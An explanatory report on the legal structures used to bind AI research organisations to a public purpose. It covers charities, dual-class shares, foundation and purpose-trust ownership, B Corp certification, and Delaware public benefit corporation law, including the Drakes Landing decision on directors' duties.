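# Benefit corporations, charities and foundation-owned companies as governance structures for AI research organisations

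## What determines whether an organisation keeps to its purpose?

Founders use benefit corporations, charities, foundation-owned companies and purpose trusts when they want an organisation to serve a public purpose as well as, or instead of, its investors. The AI research organisation OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later placed a business under the charity's control. Anthropic is a benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh other interests as well as those of shareholders, and a trust elects most of its board. Outside AI, foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the watchmaker Rolex.

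These structures address a funding problem. Advanced AI research needs very large sums, mostly for computing power and for staff whom richer firms also want. When OpenAI added a commercial arm in 2019, it expected that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the following years. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) compares the $124 million that Anthropic raised in its first major funding round, in 2021, with a median of $11 million for such rounds. Few donors give on that scale. Investors do, but they usually ask for ownership or influence in return.

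*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual terms on which venture capital funds finance start-ups. The investors insist on board seats because a stake in a young company is risky and a seat helps reduce the risk. They also take preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack. Their board seats give them a say in hiring and firing executives, in the budget and in any sale of the company. Each investor that leads a large round usually gains a seat, as Weiss explains, so a board that the founders controlled at the start often becomes evenly split and may end with an investor majority. Investors can gain vetoes over major decisions even earlier. Founders who are sincere about a public purpose can therefore find themselves, after four or five rounds, sharing a board with people who have no particular reason to care about it.

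### Five questions to ask of any structure

A company is a legal person, so it can own property and sign contracts in its own name. Its investors can receive shares, and an ordinary share carries a vote and a claim on profits. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which manages the company or supervises the executives who do. Each director owes fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty on behalf of someone else. The charter, the founding document that the founders file with the state, sets out the company's purpose and the rights attached to its shares. American start-ups typically incorporate in Delaware, as Anthropic and OpenAI's business did, so the rules below are mostly Delaware's.

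A statement of purpose in the charter settles very little by itself. How far it binds anyone depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who receives the surplus?
2. Who appoints and removes the board?
3. What must the directors aim at?
4. Who can sue if they do not?
5. Who can change the purpose?

The answers to this question depend on one another. A demanding duty has little effect if nobody can enforce it in court, and a duty that shareholders can enforce may last only until they and the board agree to remove it from the charter.

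### Why a charity cannot sell shares in itself

In an ordinary company, the surplus left after costs in effect goes to the shareholders, either as dividends or as a higher price when they sell their shares.

A charity is a non-profit organisation with a charitable purpose, such as education or scientific research, and is usually exempt from tax. It has no owners. A non-profit may not pay its surplus to the people who control it, a rule the legal scholar Henry Hansmann called the non-distribution constraint in 1980. A charity can still make a surplus and pay its staff reasonable salaries, but it may not share out what remains among its founders, directors or backers. Under American tax law's version of the rule, none of a tax-exempt charity's earnings may go to private shareholders or individuals (Eldar and Ørberg, *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, 2026).

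An investor who buys a share buys a claim on surplus. The claim may pay off through dividends, a division of the assets if the company closes, or resale to another investor. A charity can offer private buyers none of these, so it cannot raise money by selling a stake in its success. It can still accept donations, charge for services and borrow at ordinary interest. Charities that want to raise money from investors commonly do so by controlling a separate company that sells shares.

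Hansmann argues that organisations accept such a handicap because it makes them easier to trust. A patient who arrives at a hospital in an emergency cannot compare alternatives, and may reasonably prefer a hospital where nobody in charge profits from skimping. Hwang and Lund, in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, doubt that trust is the full explanation, since non-profits also control breweries and furniture makers, whose customers can judge the product for themselves. They also point out that shareholders elect directors, put forward proposals and inspect the books, and a charity has no shareholders. The constraint therefore removes the usual monitor along with one motive for abandoning the purpose. Hwang and Lund argue that a strong sense of purpose among managers and employees can make up for the missing monitor. This is more plausible when staff joined for the purpose than when they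 also hold valuable shares in a subsidiary.

### Votes without money, and money without votes

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages a Delaware company by default, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause. A charter can change these defaults substantially. Under the *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, it can create several classes of shares, with full, limited or no voting powers. It can also give one class the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause.

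Lawyers distinguish control rights (the powers to vote and appoint directors) from economic rights (the claims on dividends and sale proceeds). A share can carry either kind without the other.

Suppose that a company, Lantern Research, issues a million Class A shares and a single Class B share. Investors buy the Class A shares for $100 each, or $100 million in total. These shares carry all the rights to dividends and sale proceeds, but no votes. A charity buys the Class B share for $1, which lets it elect and remove the whole board. If Lantern pays out $10 million in dividends, the investors receive all of it, at $10 a share. If the board delays a profitable product because it seems unsafe, only the charity can replace the directors. If the charity also acquired 300,000 Class A shares, it would receive $3 million of that dividend, but its control over the board would not change.

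The investors also cannot remove the charity's special rights without its consent. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* provisions require a separate vote of any class whose special rights an amendment would harm, and the charity holds the only share in its class. The investors have much the same vote on amendments that would harm their dividend rights, although they vote on nothing else.

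The Delaware Supreme Court considered an actual share of this kind in *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966). Two families, the Cohens and the Lehrmans, held equal voting power in the grocery company Giant Food, and each elected two directors. In 1949, to avoid deadlock, they created a new class consisting of one share with a face value of $10. The share carried no dividends and entitled its holder only to its face value if the company closed, but it elected a fifth director. The company's lawyer, Joseph Danzansky, received the share and elected himself. In 1964 the board voted three to two to make Danzansky president, with both Lehrman directors opposed, and Jacob Lehrman sued. He argued, among other things, that public policy forbade a share with a vote but no real stake in the business.

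The court disagreed. It held that Delaware law allows stock with only voting rights as well as stock with only property rights, and that neither the single share nor its nominal price made any legal difference. The $10 share therefore carried the deciding seat on the board, even though Giant Food had sold the public 200,000 non-voting shares for more than $3 million. The case has limits as a precedent for Lantern. The share elected only one of five directors, and every voting shareholder had agreed to create it. Any four of the five directors could also cancel it by repaying the $10. Anyone assessing a controlling share should look for a similar cancellation clause.

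A charity, a foundation or a trust could hold such a share. In continental Europe a foundation is an ownerless legal entity with its own assets, a board and a purpose in its charter. In the United States the term is mostly a tax category. A private foundation there is a charity funded by one or a few donors, and according to Eldar and Ørberg it generally faces a tax of up to 200% if it keeps more than 20% of a company's voting stock. In a trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of others, normally particular people. The trustees of a purpose trust serve a stated aim instead, and Delaware passed a law for perpetual trusts of this kind in 2008. The clothing company Patagonia splits its shares between a purpose trust, which has voting control, and a separate non-profit, which has 98% of the rights to the cash.

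If a foundation or trust holds the votes, someone still has to choose its board or trustees. Often the sitting members choose their own successors, which keeps investors out but also means that no outsider can vote out members who have lost interest in the purpose or are bad at the job. Formal votes are also only part of control. Weiss argues that suppliers of capital or computing power can put pressure on a board they have no right to appoint, because the board may give way rather than let the organisation fail.

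### Duties, lawsuits and amendments

On the usual view, the directors of an ordinary company must serve its shareholders' financial interests. A charity's directors must pursue its charitable purpose. Benefit corporations fall in between. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) section requires their boards to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. Weiss thinks the gap between an ordinary company and a benefit corporation is smaller than it looks, because directors of an ordinary company may already put safety first if they can plausibly present it as good for shareholders in the long term, and courts rarely second-guess them. That seems right, but the same latitude also protects directors who choose not to put safety first.

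Who can enforce an organisation's purpose varies between structures. Shareholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company. In a benefit corporation, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balancing duty. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) sets the threshold at 2% of the shares or, for a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Customers and the wider public cannot sue over this duty, even where the stated benefit is for them.

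A charity has no shareholders to sue it. In the United States, the main enforcer is the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who oversees charities on the public's behalf. Eldar and Ørberg consider this enforcement often weak, as attorneys general have limited resources and act infrequently. But the attorneys general of Delaware and California did review OpenAI's restructuring before it took effect in 2025. Many European countries have dedicated foundation authorities, which can demand information from a foundation's board and replace its members but cannot overturn the business decisions of the company the foundation controls. In one Danish case, a company had distributed only 6% of its surplus, and the regulators insisted that the foundation, as sole owner, use its influence to secure adequate distributions.

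Amending the charter can undo all of this. In a Delaware company, the board must propose the change and the holders of a majority of the voting stock must then approve it. Shareholders cannot start the process themselves (Open Casebook, *DGCL Sec. 242*), so the board and the shareholders each have a veto. Founders who want a stronger mission lock (any legal device that makes the purpose hard to change or ignore) can write a higher voting threshold into the charter, which later shareholders can remove only by the same higher vote.

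A majority of the governing body of a Delaware charity without stock can amend its charter, unless the charter also requires the approval of members. A charity's purpose can therefore be procedurally easier to rewrite than a company's. However, other parts of charity law prevent the board from making assets that donors gave for a charitable purpose available for private gain by changing the charter's wording. A board that tried to use them that way would risk the charity's tax exemption and a suit from the attorney general. The Delaware Code also bars a non-profit without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation, Delaware's version of the benefit corporation.

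The table gives the usual answers to the five questions, though individual charters vary a good deal. The answers are based on American law, mainly Delaware's, except those for the foundation-owned company, which are based on European practice. The table omits B Corp certification, a private label from the non-profit B Lab, because it is not a legal form.

| Structure | Who receives the surplus? | Who appoints and removes the board? | What must the directors aim at? | Who can sue if they do not? | Who can change the purpose? |
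|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Shareholders with votes | Shareholders' financial interests | Shareholders | The board and a majority of the voting stock, together |
| Benefit corporation (Delaware) | Shareholders | Shareholders with votes | A balance of shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected and the stated public benefit | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less | The board and a majority of the voting stock, together |
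| Charity | No private person; it stays with the charitable purpose | Usually the sitting board | The charitable purpose | Mainly the attorney general | The board, within the limits of charity law |
| Foundation-owned company | The foundation and any other shareholders | The foundation, through its votes | Usually commercial success, which funds the foundation's giving; sometimes a social mission of the company's own | Shareholders, including the foundation; a public authority supervises the foundation itself | For the company, its board and the foundation; for the foundation, usually its board with an authority's consent |
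| Company under a purpose trust | Holders of the economic rights | The trustees, for the seats that the trust controls | Whatever the company's own form requires; the trustees must serve the trust's purpose | Shareholders, against directors; usually an enforcer whom the trust deed names, against trustees | For the company, its board and voting shareholders, including the trust where its shares carry that vote; for the trust, whoever its deed empowers |

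## What does B Corp certification require, and what does it leave open?

B Lab, a non-profit founded in 2006, owns the trademark "Certified B Corporation" and licenses it to for-profit companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Companies of many legal forms can hold the certificate. More than 11,000 do, according to B Lab's *2027 Certification Fee Updates*. A research charity cannot hold it, but a company it controls could apply.

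### Four names that sound alike

B Corp certification is separate from the benefit corporation, which is a legal form, though people often confuse the two. *Stakeholder Governance*, published by B Lab's Latin American partner Sistema B, reports that 44 American states have benefit corporation statutes, as do countries including Italy, France and Colombia. Some companies have both the certificate and the legal form, but neither implies the other. B Lab's *What's the difference between a Certified B Corp and a benefit corporation?* explains that a benefit corporation does not have to meet B Lab's standards. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), but that alone is not evidence that either is certified.

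California law calls a charity a "nonprofit public benefit corporation", a name easily confused with Delaware's for-profit "public benefit corporation".

| Name | What it is | Who grants the status | Can it pay profits to investors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified B Corp | A private certificate | An auditor that B Lab has approved, with a trademark licence from B Lab | Yes |
| Benefit corporation | A legal form for companies | The state or country where the company incorporates | Yes |
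| Public benefit corporation (Delaware) | Delaware's version of the benefit corporation | Delaware | Yes |
| Nonprofit public benefit corporation (California) | A charity | California | No |

### How a company gets the certificate

B Lab rewrote its standards in 2025, and all applicants now use version 2. Version 2.1 appeared in August 2025. According to its change log, B Lab replaced it with version 2.2 on 20 February 2026, mostly to revise the rules on which companies may apply.

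An applicant must have operated for at least 12 months, comply with the law and agree to be open about its performance. It also cannot be significantly involved in fossil fuels, gambling, pornography, prisons, tobacco or weapons. Under version 2.1, according to B Lab's *August 2025 FAQs* (2025), a company was ineligible if it earned 1% or more of its annual revenue from clients in any one of these industries. Version 2.2 focuses on direct involvement and a list of ineligible products and services. AI development is not an excluded industry, but a developer that sells to arms makers would need to check that list.

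The company then answers 14 yes-or-no questions about risky practices, agrees with B Lab which of its subsidiaries and brands the certificate will cover, and assesses itself on seven topics:

- purpose and stakeholder governance
- fair work
- justice, equity, diversity and inclusion
- human rights
- climate action
- environmental stewardship and circularity
- government affairs and collective action

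Each topic has minimum requirements that vary with the company's size and sector. B Lab's *Updates to new standards from second public consultation stage* describes some specific ones. Companies with staff must pay collectively bargained wages or at least work towards a living wage. If they cannot yet pay a living wage, they must take other steps, such as publishing the ratio between their highest and lowest pay. Larger companies need outside validation of their climate targets. Companies must also disclose their political contributions and the main positions they lobby for, which would be useful to know about an AI developer.

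An outside auditor then checks the self-assessment. The audit takes one to ten days, according to Brown (2025), *Certifying on the New B Lab Standards*. If the auditor finds a systemic failure, such as having no method for setting fair wages, the company has six months to fix it and can't be certified until it does. Isolated lapses can wait until the next audit. The certificate lasts five years, with further requirements due in the third and fifth years. Small companies are audited only at the start and in those two years, while larger ones can expect an audit roughly every year.

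According to B Lab's *What to expect from your initial B Corp Certification audit*, the auditor makes the final decision on certification. The company pays the auditor, but B Lab assigns it, so an applicant cannot simply choose a lenient one. B Lab still has some financial interest in the outcome, because it collects an annual licence fee from every certified company.

In the United States and Canada, that fee for 2027 runs from $1,470, for companies with revenue of up to $5 million, to $52,500 for those approaching $1 billion. Larger companies must request a quote. New applicants also pay B Lab between $250 and $30,000 for the initial review. For the smallest companies, B Lab estimates audit costs of about $3,300 to $4,300 over five years, bringing their total for that period to roughly $11,000 to $12,000 at 2027 rates. The cost would not deter a well-funded AI developer, though the staff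 time might be a burden.

### What changed from the earlier scheme

Until the new standards took effect, a company needed 80 out of 200 points across five areas, with no minimum in any area (Linklaters, *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes*). A company could therefore make up for a poor environmental record by treating its staff well. B Lab verified the results itself, and companies had to repeat the process every three years. They did not have to improve in the meantime, as long as they kept at least 80 points.

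European law was one reason for the change. Since 27 September 2026, the EU's Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive has banned sustainability labels in consumer marketing unless a public authority established the label or it is based on a certification scheme that meets minimum standards of transparency and credibility. B Lab concluded that its old scheme did not comply. It told affected companies they would lose the right to use the logo on that date unless they had recertified under version 2 or signed an amendment to their existing agreement. The directive can apply to companies based outside the EU, so an American developer that used the logo to market a chatbot subscription to European consumers would have to comply.

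### The change to the company's charter

Most of B Lab's requirements concern how a company behaves, but one changes its legal obligations. The company must adopt a purpose clause committing it to a material positive impact on society and the environment, and a clause requiring its directors to consider everyone the business affects. According to B Lab's *FR2* guidance, both clauses must be in the charter or an equivalent governing document. Bylaws (a company's internal rules) and board guidelines do not count.

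How a company does this depends on where it incorporated. A corporation in a place without a benefit corporation statute amends its charter, if local law allows. Where such a statute exists, the corporation must convert to a benefit corporation by a deadline, according to a law-firm guide on JD Supra. A Delaware corporation would become a PBC. A company that is already a PBC has little left to change. It may have to widen its stated purpose, because Delaware accepts one as narrow as a scientific or artistic benefit, while B Lab wants a commitment to both society and the environment.

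Most companies with less than $10 million in revenue and fewer than 50 full-time employees must make the legal change before they receive the certificate. Companies above either threshold can make it afterwards, and those that have to become benefit corporations get up to two years. If Lantern Research, the imaginary AI company from the previous section, were an ordinary Delaware corporation with 200 employees, it could display the logo for almost two years without any change to its directors' legal duties.

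### What the standards ask of AI companies

One of the 14 risk questions in B Lab's *Foundation Requirements* is whether, in the past fiscal year, the company distributed a digital product that uses artificial intelligence. The question is so broad that a shop with a chatbot in its app would presumably answer yes, as would the developer of the model behind the chatbot. But a laboratory that trained a powerful model and released nothing could answer no.

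Answering yes does not disqualify a company, but it can add requirements to investigate and manage possible harms. B Lab's *Managing negative impact through the Foundation Requirement* gives two examples from outside AI. A small company that earns half its revenue from alcohol must carry out a human rights assessment that it could otherwise skip. A very large company that sells hazardous chemicals gets no new requirements, because all of them already apply to a company of its size, but it must consider the chemicals in its existing environmental assessment. A very large AI developer that answered yes would therefore probably face few or no new requirements. The answers appear on the company's public profile. In August 2025 B Lab said it would not verify them, although it would investigate a complaint that a company had misrepresented its risks.

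The added requirements come from B Lab's general rules on governance, human rights and the environment. None of the seven topics is devoted to AI, and B Lab's summaries of them mention no duty to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft or delay an unsafe release. The closest requirement is that large companies identify important issues the standards do not cover, set targets for them and report progress each year. A developer could treat catastrophic misuse of its models as one of these issues, but it would set its own targets, much as it would under a voluntary safety policy.

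At least one company in the AI supply chain, Sama, holds the certificate. It labels data and evaluates models, with a workforce in East Africa. Sama's score under the old scheme rose from 98.5 in 2020 to 118.4, according to AI News' *Sama Earns B Corp Recertification, Releases 2024 Impact Report*. No major developer of AI models appears to have announced a certification, though checking B Lab's directory would give stronger evidence than searching for announcements.

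### What the certificate does not do

Certification bears on only two of the five questions in the previous section. It affects the directors' aims, through the new charter clauses, and gives shareholders some further grounds for holding directors to account. A certified company can still make unlimited profits and pay them all to investors, who can continue to appoint the board.

The additional rights that come with certification belong only to shareholders, according to B Lab's more detailed guidance. A customer or neighbour who thinks a certified company has ignored their interests can complain to B Lab, but the certificate gives them no right to sue. B Lab's *The legal requirement for Certified B Corporations* can suggest otherwise, because it describes certified companies as "legally accountable to all of their stakeholders", including workers, communities and customers.

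B Corp certification does not prevent a sale. B Lab presents the legal change it requires as giving directors more flexibility when they weigh offers, presumably because they need not take the highest price. A company can also become certified while it belongs to a larger group, as the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's did under Unilever.

Suppose a large technology company buys all of Lantern's shares after Lantern has been certified and become a PBC. Lantern must notify B Lab within 90 days and may face another audit. The buyer can let the certification lapse if it decides the logo is not worth the trouble. The charter clauses would remain, but the buyer now has every vote and B Lab has none, so the buyer can elect a board that proposes removing the clauses and then approve the proposal itself.

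B Lab's power over a company comes from controlling the use of its label. Under the contracts summarised in B Lab's *What are Certification Agreements and how to sign them*, the auditor can revoke the certificate and B Lab can revoke the licence to use the logo. Losing these could be costly for a brand whose customers look for the logo, but would probably matter much less to an AI developer that sells mainly to other businesses on the quality of its models.

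### B Lab's case and the critics' case

B Lab argues that its legal requirement protects a company's mission when new investors arrive or the leadership changes. B Lab's *Connection between the B Corp Legal Requirement and the PSG 1 Requirement* describes the requirement as a "legal shield" for directors against shareholders who would put profits first. This is a reasonable argument for changing the charter but a weaker one for getting certified, since a Delaware company can become a PBC without B Lab's involvement, as Anthropic did. Certification adds an outside check on conduct and a commercial reason to keep the charter clauses, because a company that removed them would risk losing the right to use the logo.

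Critics have mainly attacked the standards. Before the new rules took effect, the Australian consumer group Choice's *B Corps* reported complaints that the criteria were vague and too easy to meet. According to A&L Goodbody's *Evolving B Corp certification* (2026), companies with poor sustainability records became certified, long-standing B Corps protested, and some left, including the soap maker Dr. Bronner's. The law firm also notes that hundreds of certified companies appear to have scored only just above 80 points.

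The new standards go a fair way towards answering these complaints, because a company can no longer offset a failure on one topic with a success on another, and someone other than B Lab now checks the evidence. The first companies certified under version 2 are less than a year into their five-year terms, so it is too early to tell whether auditors will be willing to withdraw a certificate from a large, well-known company. For AI, the biggest problem is that the standards measure general corporate conduct, and the reforms do little to change this. A developer could pay its staff well, cut its emissions, disclose its lobbying and pass every audit while releasing a model that its own researchers considered unsafe.

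## What does benefit corporation law require of directors?

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets out the legal duties of a benefit corporation, which apply with or without a certificate. The state legislature passed the subchapter's eight short sections in 2013 and has amended them since. Ordinary Delaware company law still applies to a public benefit corporation (PBC) except where these sections differ from it, mainly in what directors must consider and who can sue them over it.

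Law firm Weil's briefing *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be soon. In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, became the first court to explain in a written decision what a PBC's directors owe its shareholders. The case concerned a student lender.

### The stated benefit and the balancing requirement

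A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost any positive effect, or reduction in a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. The statute's examples include artistic, educational, scientific and technological effects. The benefit can be as broad as OpenAI's aim that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, or as narrow as keeping a local orchestra running. The subchapter sets no minimum amount of good that the company must do, and no official is responsible for reviewing the company's choice of benefit.

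Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the public benefit, shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects, but the statute does not define "balances". It gives the three interests no weights or order of priority, so one board could put the public benefit first in nearly every decision and another could usually put profit first. A board that ignored one of the interests altogether would breach the section. It is also unclear who counts as affected, so the board has to decide. For the developer of a popular AI model, the group could include users, the workers who label its data, people whose jobs the model replaces, and anyone whom a criminal might harm with its help.

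### The safe harbour

Section 365(b) limits the duty in two ways. First, it rules out any duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. If a PBC's charter promises safe AI for humanity, that promise creates no legal duty to any particular person. The directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, as they would in an ordinary company.

The section then gives directors a safe harbour, which treats them as having met their duties if their balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, Greco and Guarnera (2026) compare this to the business judgment rule, under which courts normally leave a business decision alone if the directors informed themselves, acted honestly and had no personal stake in it.

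Under section 365(c), owning shares in the PBC does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in decisions that balance profit against purpose, unless it would also do so in an ordinary company. Without this rule, the safe harbour would be of little use to start-ups, whose directors often hold a lot of stock.

Section 365(c) also limits directors' liability for damages. Delaware companies can include a charter clause freeing directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. If a PBC has such a clause, directors with no conflict of interest who fail to balance the three interests will normally owe no damages, because the statute does not treat that failure as disloyalty or bad faith. The original law, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, gave directors this protection only if the charter included it. The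 legislature reversed the default in 2020, so directors now have it unless the charter removes it. Founders who want a stricter duty can remove the protection, but may then find it harder to recruit directors.

### Who can sue, with numbers

Plaintiffs can combine their holdings to reach the threshold in section 367, which is 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. They must hold the shares on the day they file.

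Suppose a private PBC is worth $500 billion and all its shares have the same value. The plaintiffs would need $10 billion of stock. A few founders and large investors might hold that much. Smaller holders can combine their holdings, but a thousand employees with $5 million of stock each would have only half the required amount.

If the same company listed its shares at $83 each, the plaintiffs would need only about 24,100 shares, or 0.0004% of the company. Listing would reduce the required holding by a factor of 5,000. The 2% threshold still applies to listed companies worth less than $100 million, because 2% of their shares is worth less than the alternative threshold of $2 million.

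Users, staff and members of the public cannot sue under this provision, though an employee who owns shares can join a suit as a shareholder. The subchapter also gives the state attorney general no role. State attorneys general could influence OpenAI's restructuring because a charity controlled the business. The Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* suggests that smaller companies that drift from their missions are unlikely to attract the same attention.

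### The report that directors owe to shareholders

Under section 366, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The statement must cover the objectives the board has set, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual results measured against those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

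The board chooses the objectives and standards, then assesses the company against them. A laboratory could set an objective of publishing ten safety papers, report that it published twelve, and leave out an evaluation in which its newest model performed badly. The company does not have to publish the statement or hire an outside auditor, although its charter or bylaws can require either. OpenAI Group has gone further than the statute requires by agreeing with the attorneys general to publish a report every year. The Grunin Center points out that this agreement specifies no metrics, method for choosing them or external benchmark.

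Many other states based their laws on a model statute that B Lab promoted, which has stricter reporting rules than Delaware's law. It requires an annual public report that assesses the company against a third party's standard. It also allows individual directors, and shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, to sue over the company's purpose, but the court cannot award damages. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status as Welcoming* (2020) describes Delaware's terms as less onerous. Delaware makes outside assessment optional and does not require companies to appoint a benefit director or officer with particular responsibility for the public purpose.

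Outsiders cannot easily establish how many benefit corporations produce the reports they owe, partly because most states do not publish a list of these companies. The Grunin Center could verify public data in only 13 jurisdictions, which together had close to 7,000 benefit corporations. That figure probably overstates the number of active companies, since Colorado accounted for 3,057 of them and only about 1,000 of those were in good standing in April 2026. The researchers found no comprehensive public list for Delaware, which they expect is one of the main centres, or for Nevada, where Elon Musk's xAI was a benefit corporation before it gave up the status. A Delaware company can also comply fully by sending its report only to shareholders, so outsiders cannot tell whether it wrote one.

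The subchapter sets no penalty for failing to issue a report. However, the 2% threshold applies only to suits over the balancing requirement, so the statute's wording apparently allows a small shareholder to ask a court to order the company to issue one.

### How a company enters or leaves PBC status

Under Delaware's 2013 law, a company needed the approval of 90% of every class of its shares to become a PBC, and two-thirds of every class to stop being one. Even shares that normally carried no votes counted. Shareholders who opposed becoming a PBC also had appraisal rights, so they could have the Court of Chancery determine the fair value of their shares and require the company to pay it.

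The legislature has since relaxed these rules twice. In 2015 it cut the vote required to become a benefit corporation, or to stop being one, to two-thirds of the voting stock, as the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) records. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020) reports that the legislature then reduced it to a simple majority.

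| Period | Vote needed to become a PBC | Vote needed to stop being one | Could opponents of entry demand a buyout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 | 90% of every class, including non-voting shares | Two-thirds of every class, including non-voting shares | Yes |
| 2015 to 2020 | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Yes, except in most listed or widely held companies |
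| Since 2020 | A majority of the voting stock | A majority of the voting stock | No |

Suppose the founders of a PBC hold 40% of the votes and want to keep its public purpose, while everyone else wants to drop it. In 2019 the founders could have blocked the change, because it needed two-thirds of the votes. Today they would lose if the board had proposed the change. Non-voting shareholders lost their vote on such changes in 2015.

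The special votes also covered mergers that turned shares in a PBC into shares in an ordinary company, and the 2020 reduction applied to these too, according to Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Will Make It Easier*. The earlier wording did not mention mergers that paid shareholders in cash, so a buyer paying cash seems never to have needed the two-thirds vote to acquire a PBC.

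Goodwin regards the 2020 amendments as making Delaware the friendliest state for companies that want to form or become PBCs, and the amendments probably did encourage companies to try the form. But the shareholder vote required to give up PBC status matters more to a founder who wants to lock in a mission, and the law is now weaker on that point than at any time since 2013.

### Drakes Landing: the first decision on directors' duties

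Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) issued the first written decision on these duties in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* The case concerned MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC that lends to international students. The case ended before trial, so the facts come mainly from the shareholders' complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage.

In late 2024 MPower tried to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each, and failed. Its loan agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock. Tilden Park had also chosen two of the directors. On 20 January the firms offered $15 million in new financing. The day before the deadline, they increased the offer to $20 million and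 added a right to convert their existing debt into shares at $2.04 each, later negotiated up to $2.25. MPower's previous funding round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. If the firms converted their debt, they would own nearly 85% of the company.

The board approved the outline terms the next day, without the votes of Tilden Park's two directors. It then asked a special committee of three independent directors to consider the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to look for similar financing that would dilute the other shareholders less. Potential bidders had nine days in March to study MPower's records and make an offer. The complaint alleged that the adviser never approached obvious candidates, such as the student lender Sallie Mae, and that it turned away a group of existing shareholders who offered to raise $20 million.

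MPower's lawyer and its chief executive both recommended a shareholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to ask for one. But the committee approved the deal on 28 March without a shareholder vote. The deal let the two firms appoint seven directors, a majority of the board, and veto new shares, new debt, mergers and the hiring and firing of managers.

Shareholders with nearly 30% of the common stock sued the committee for breaching its duties, and the two firms for helping it do so. They relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision that requires directors who sell control of an ordinary company to seek the best price reasonably available for its shareholders. Nobody seriously disputed that this deal was a change of control, or that *Revlon* would have applied to it if MPower had been an ordinary company.

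Cook decided that the duty to get the best price does not bind the directors of a PBC, because they cannot pursue price alone and also balance it against the public benefit and the interests of people affected. But under *Revlon*, judges also examine a sale more closely to check whether the directors acted reasonably, since a change of control can tempt even directors who have no formal conflict. Cook thought that a version of this closer examination, which he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, might still apply. A court would then ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness.

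He did not have to settle that question, because he could decide the case under the safe harbour. The shareholders had to allege facts suggesting that the committee's decision failed to meet at least one of its conditions, and they had already conceded that the committee was disinterested. Their only criticism of how well it was informed was about the search for better financing, which concerned shareholders' money. They alleged nothing in their complaint about whether the committee had informed itself about MPower's public benefit or the people the deal would affect. They argued in a later brief that no balancing had taken place, but plaintiffs cannot use a brief to add facts to a complaint. Cook also noted that they could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing, but had not.

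Cook treated the remaining condition, sound judgment, as a test for waste, which requires a deal so one-sided that the company gets essentially nothing in return. MPower had received financing it badly needed, so the deal did not meet that test. He dismissed the case with prejudice, which means the shareholders cannot simply file it again.

The safe harbour also protected the two investment firms. Section 365(b) treats qualifying directors as having met their duties, so the firms could not have assisted a breach. Some of Delaware's other protections only limit the remedies against directors, and outsiders can still face a claim for assisting a breach. Section 365(b) can therefore also protect an investor that negotiates for control of a PBC.

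Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that informed and disinterested boards should have significant protection and flexibility. That seems right, but the case is weak evidence that PBC law protects a public purpose, because nobody showed that the committee had thought about students at all. As Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) notes, MPower won because the shareholders never alleged a failure to balance, and it did not have to prove from its records that the committee had done any balancing. PBC status may have changed the reasoning more than the result, because Cook said he would almost certainly have dismissed the claim against the directors anyway, under MPower's charter and section 144, a different safe harbour that also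 covers ordinary companies.

Cook also did not decide how careful directors must be to count as informed. They might have to make a reasonable effort, or only avoid gross negligence, which in Delaware is close to recklessness. He thought a shareholder could conceivably show bad faith if directors had made no attempt at balancing, but section 365(c) appears to rule out damages on that ground unless there is a conflict of interest. He did not decide whether a conflict on the wider board would count if the committee had none.

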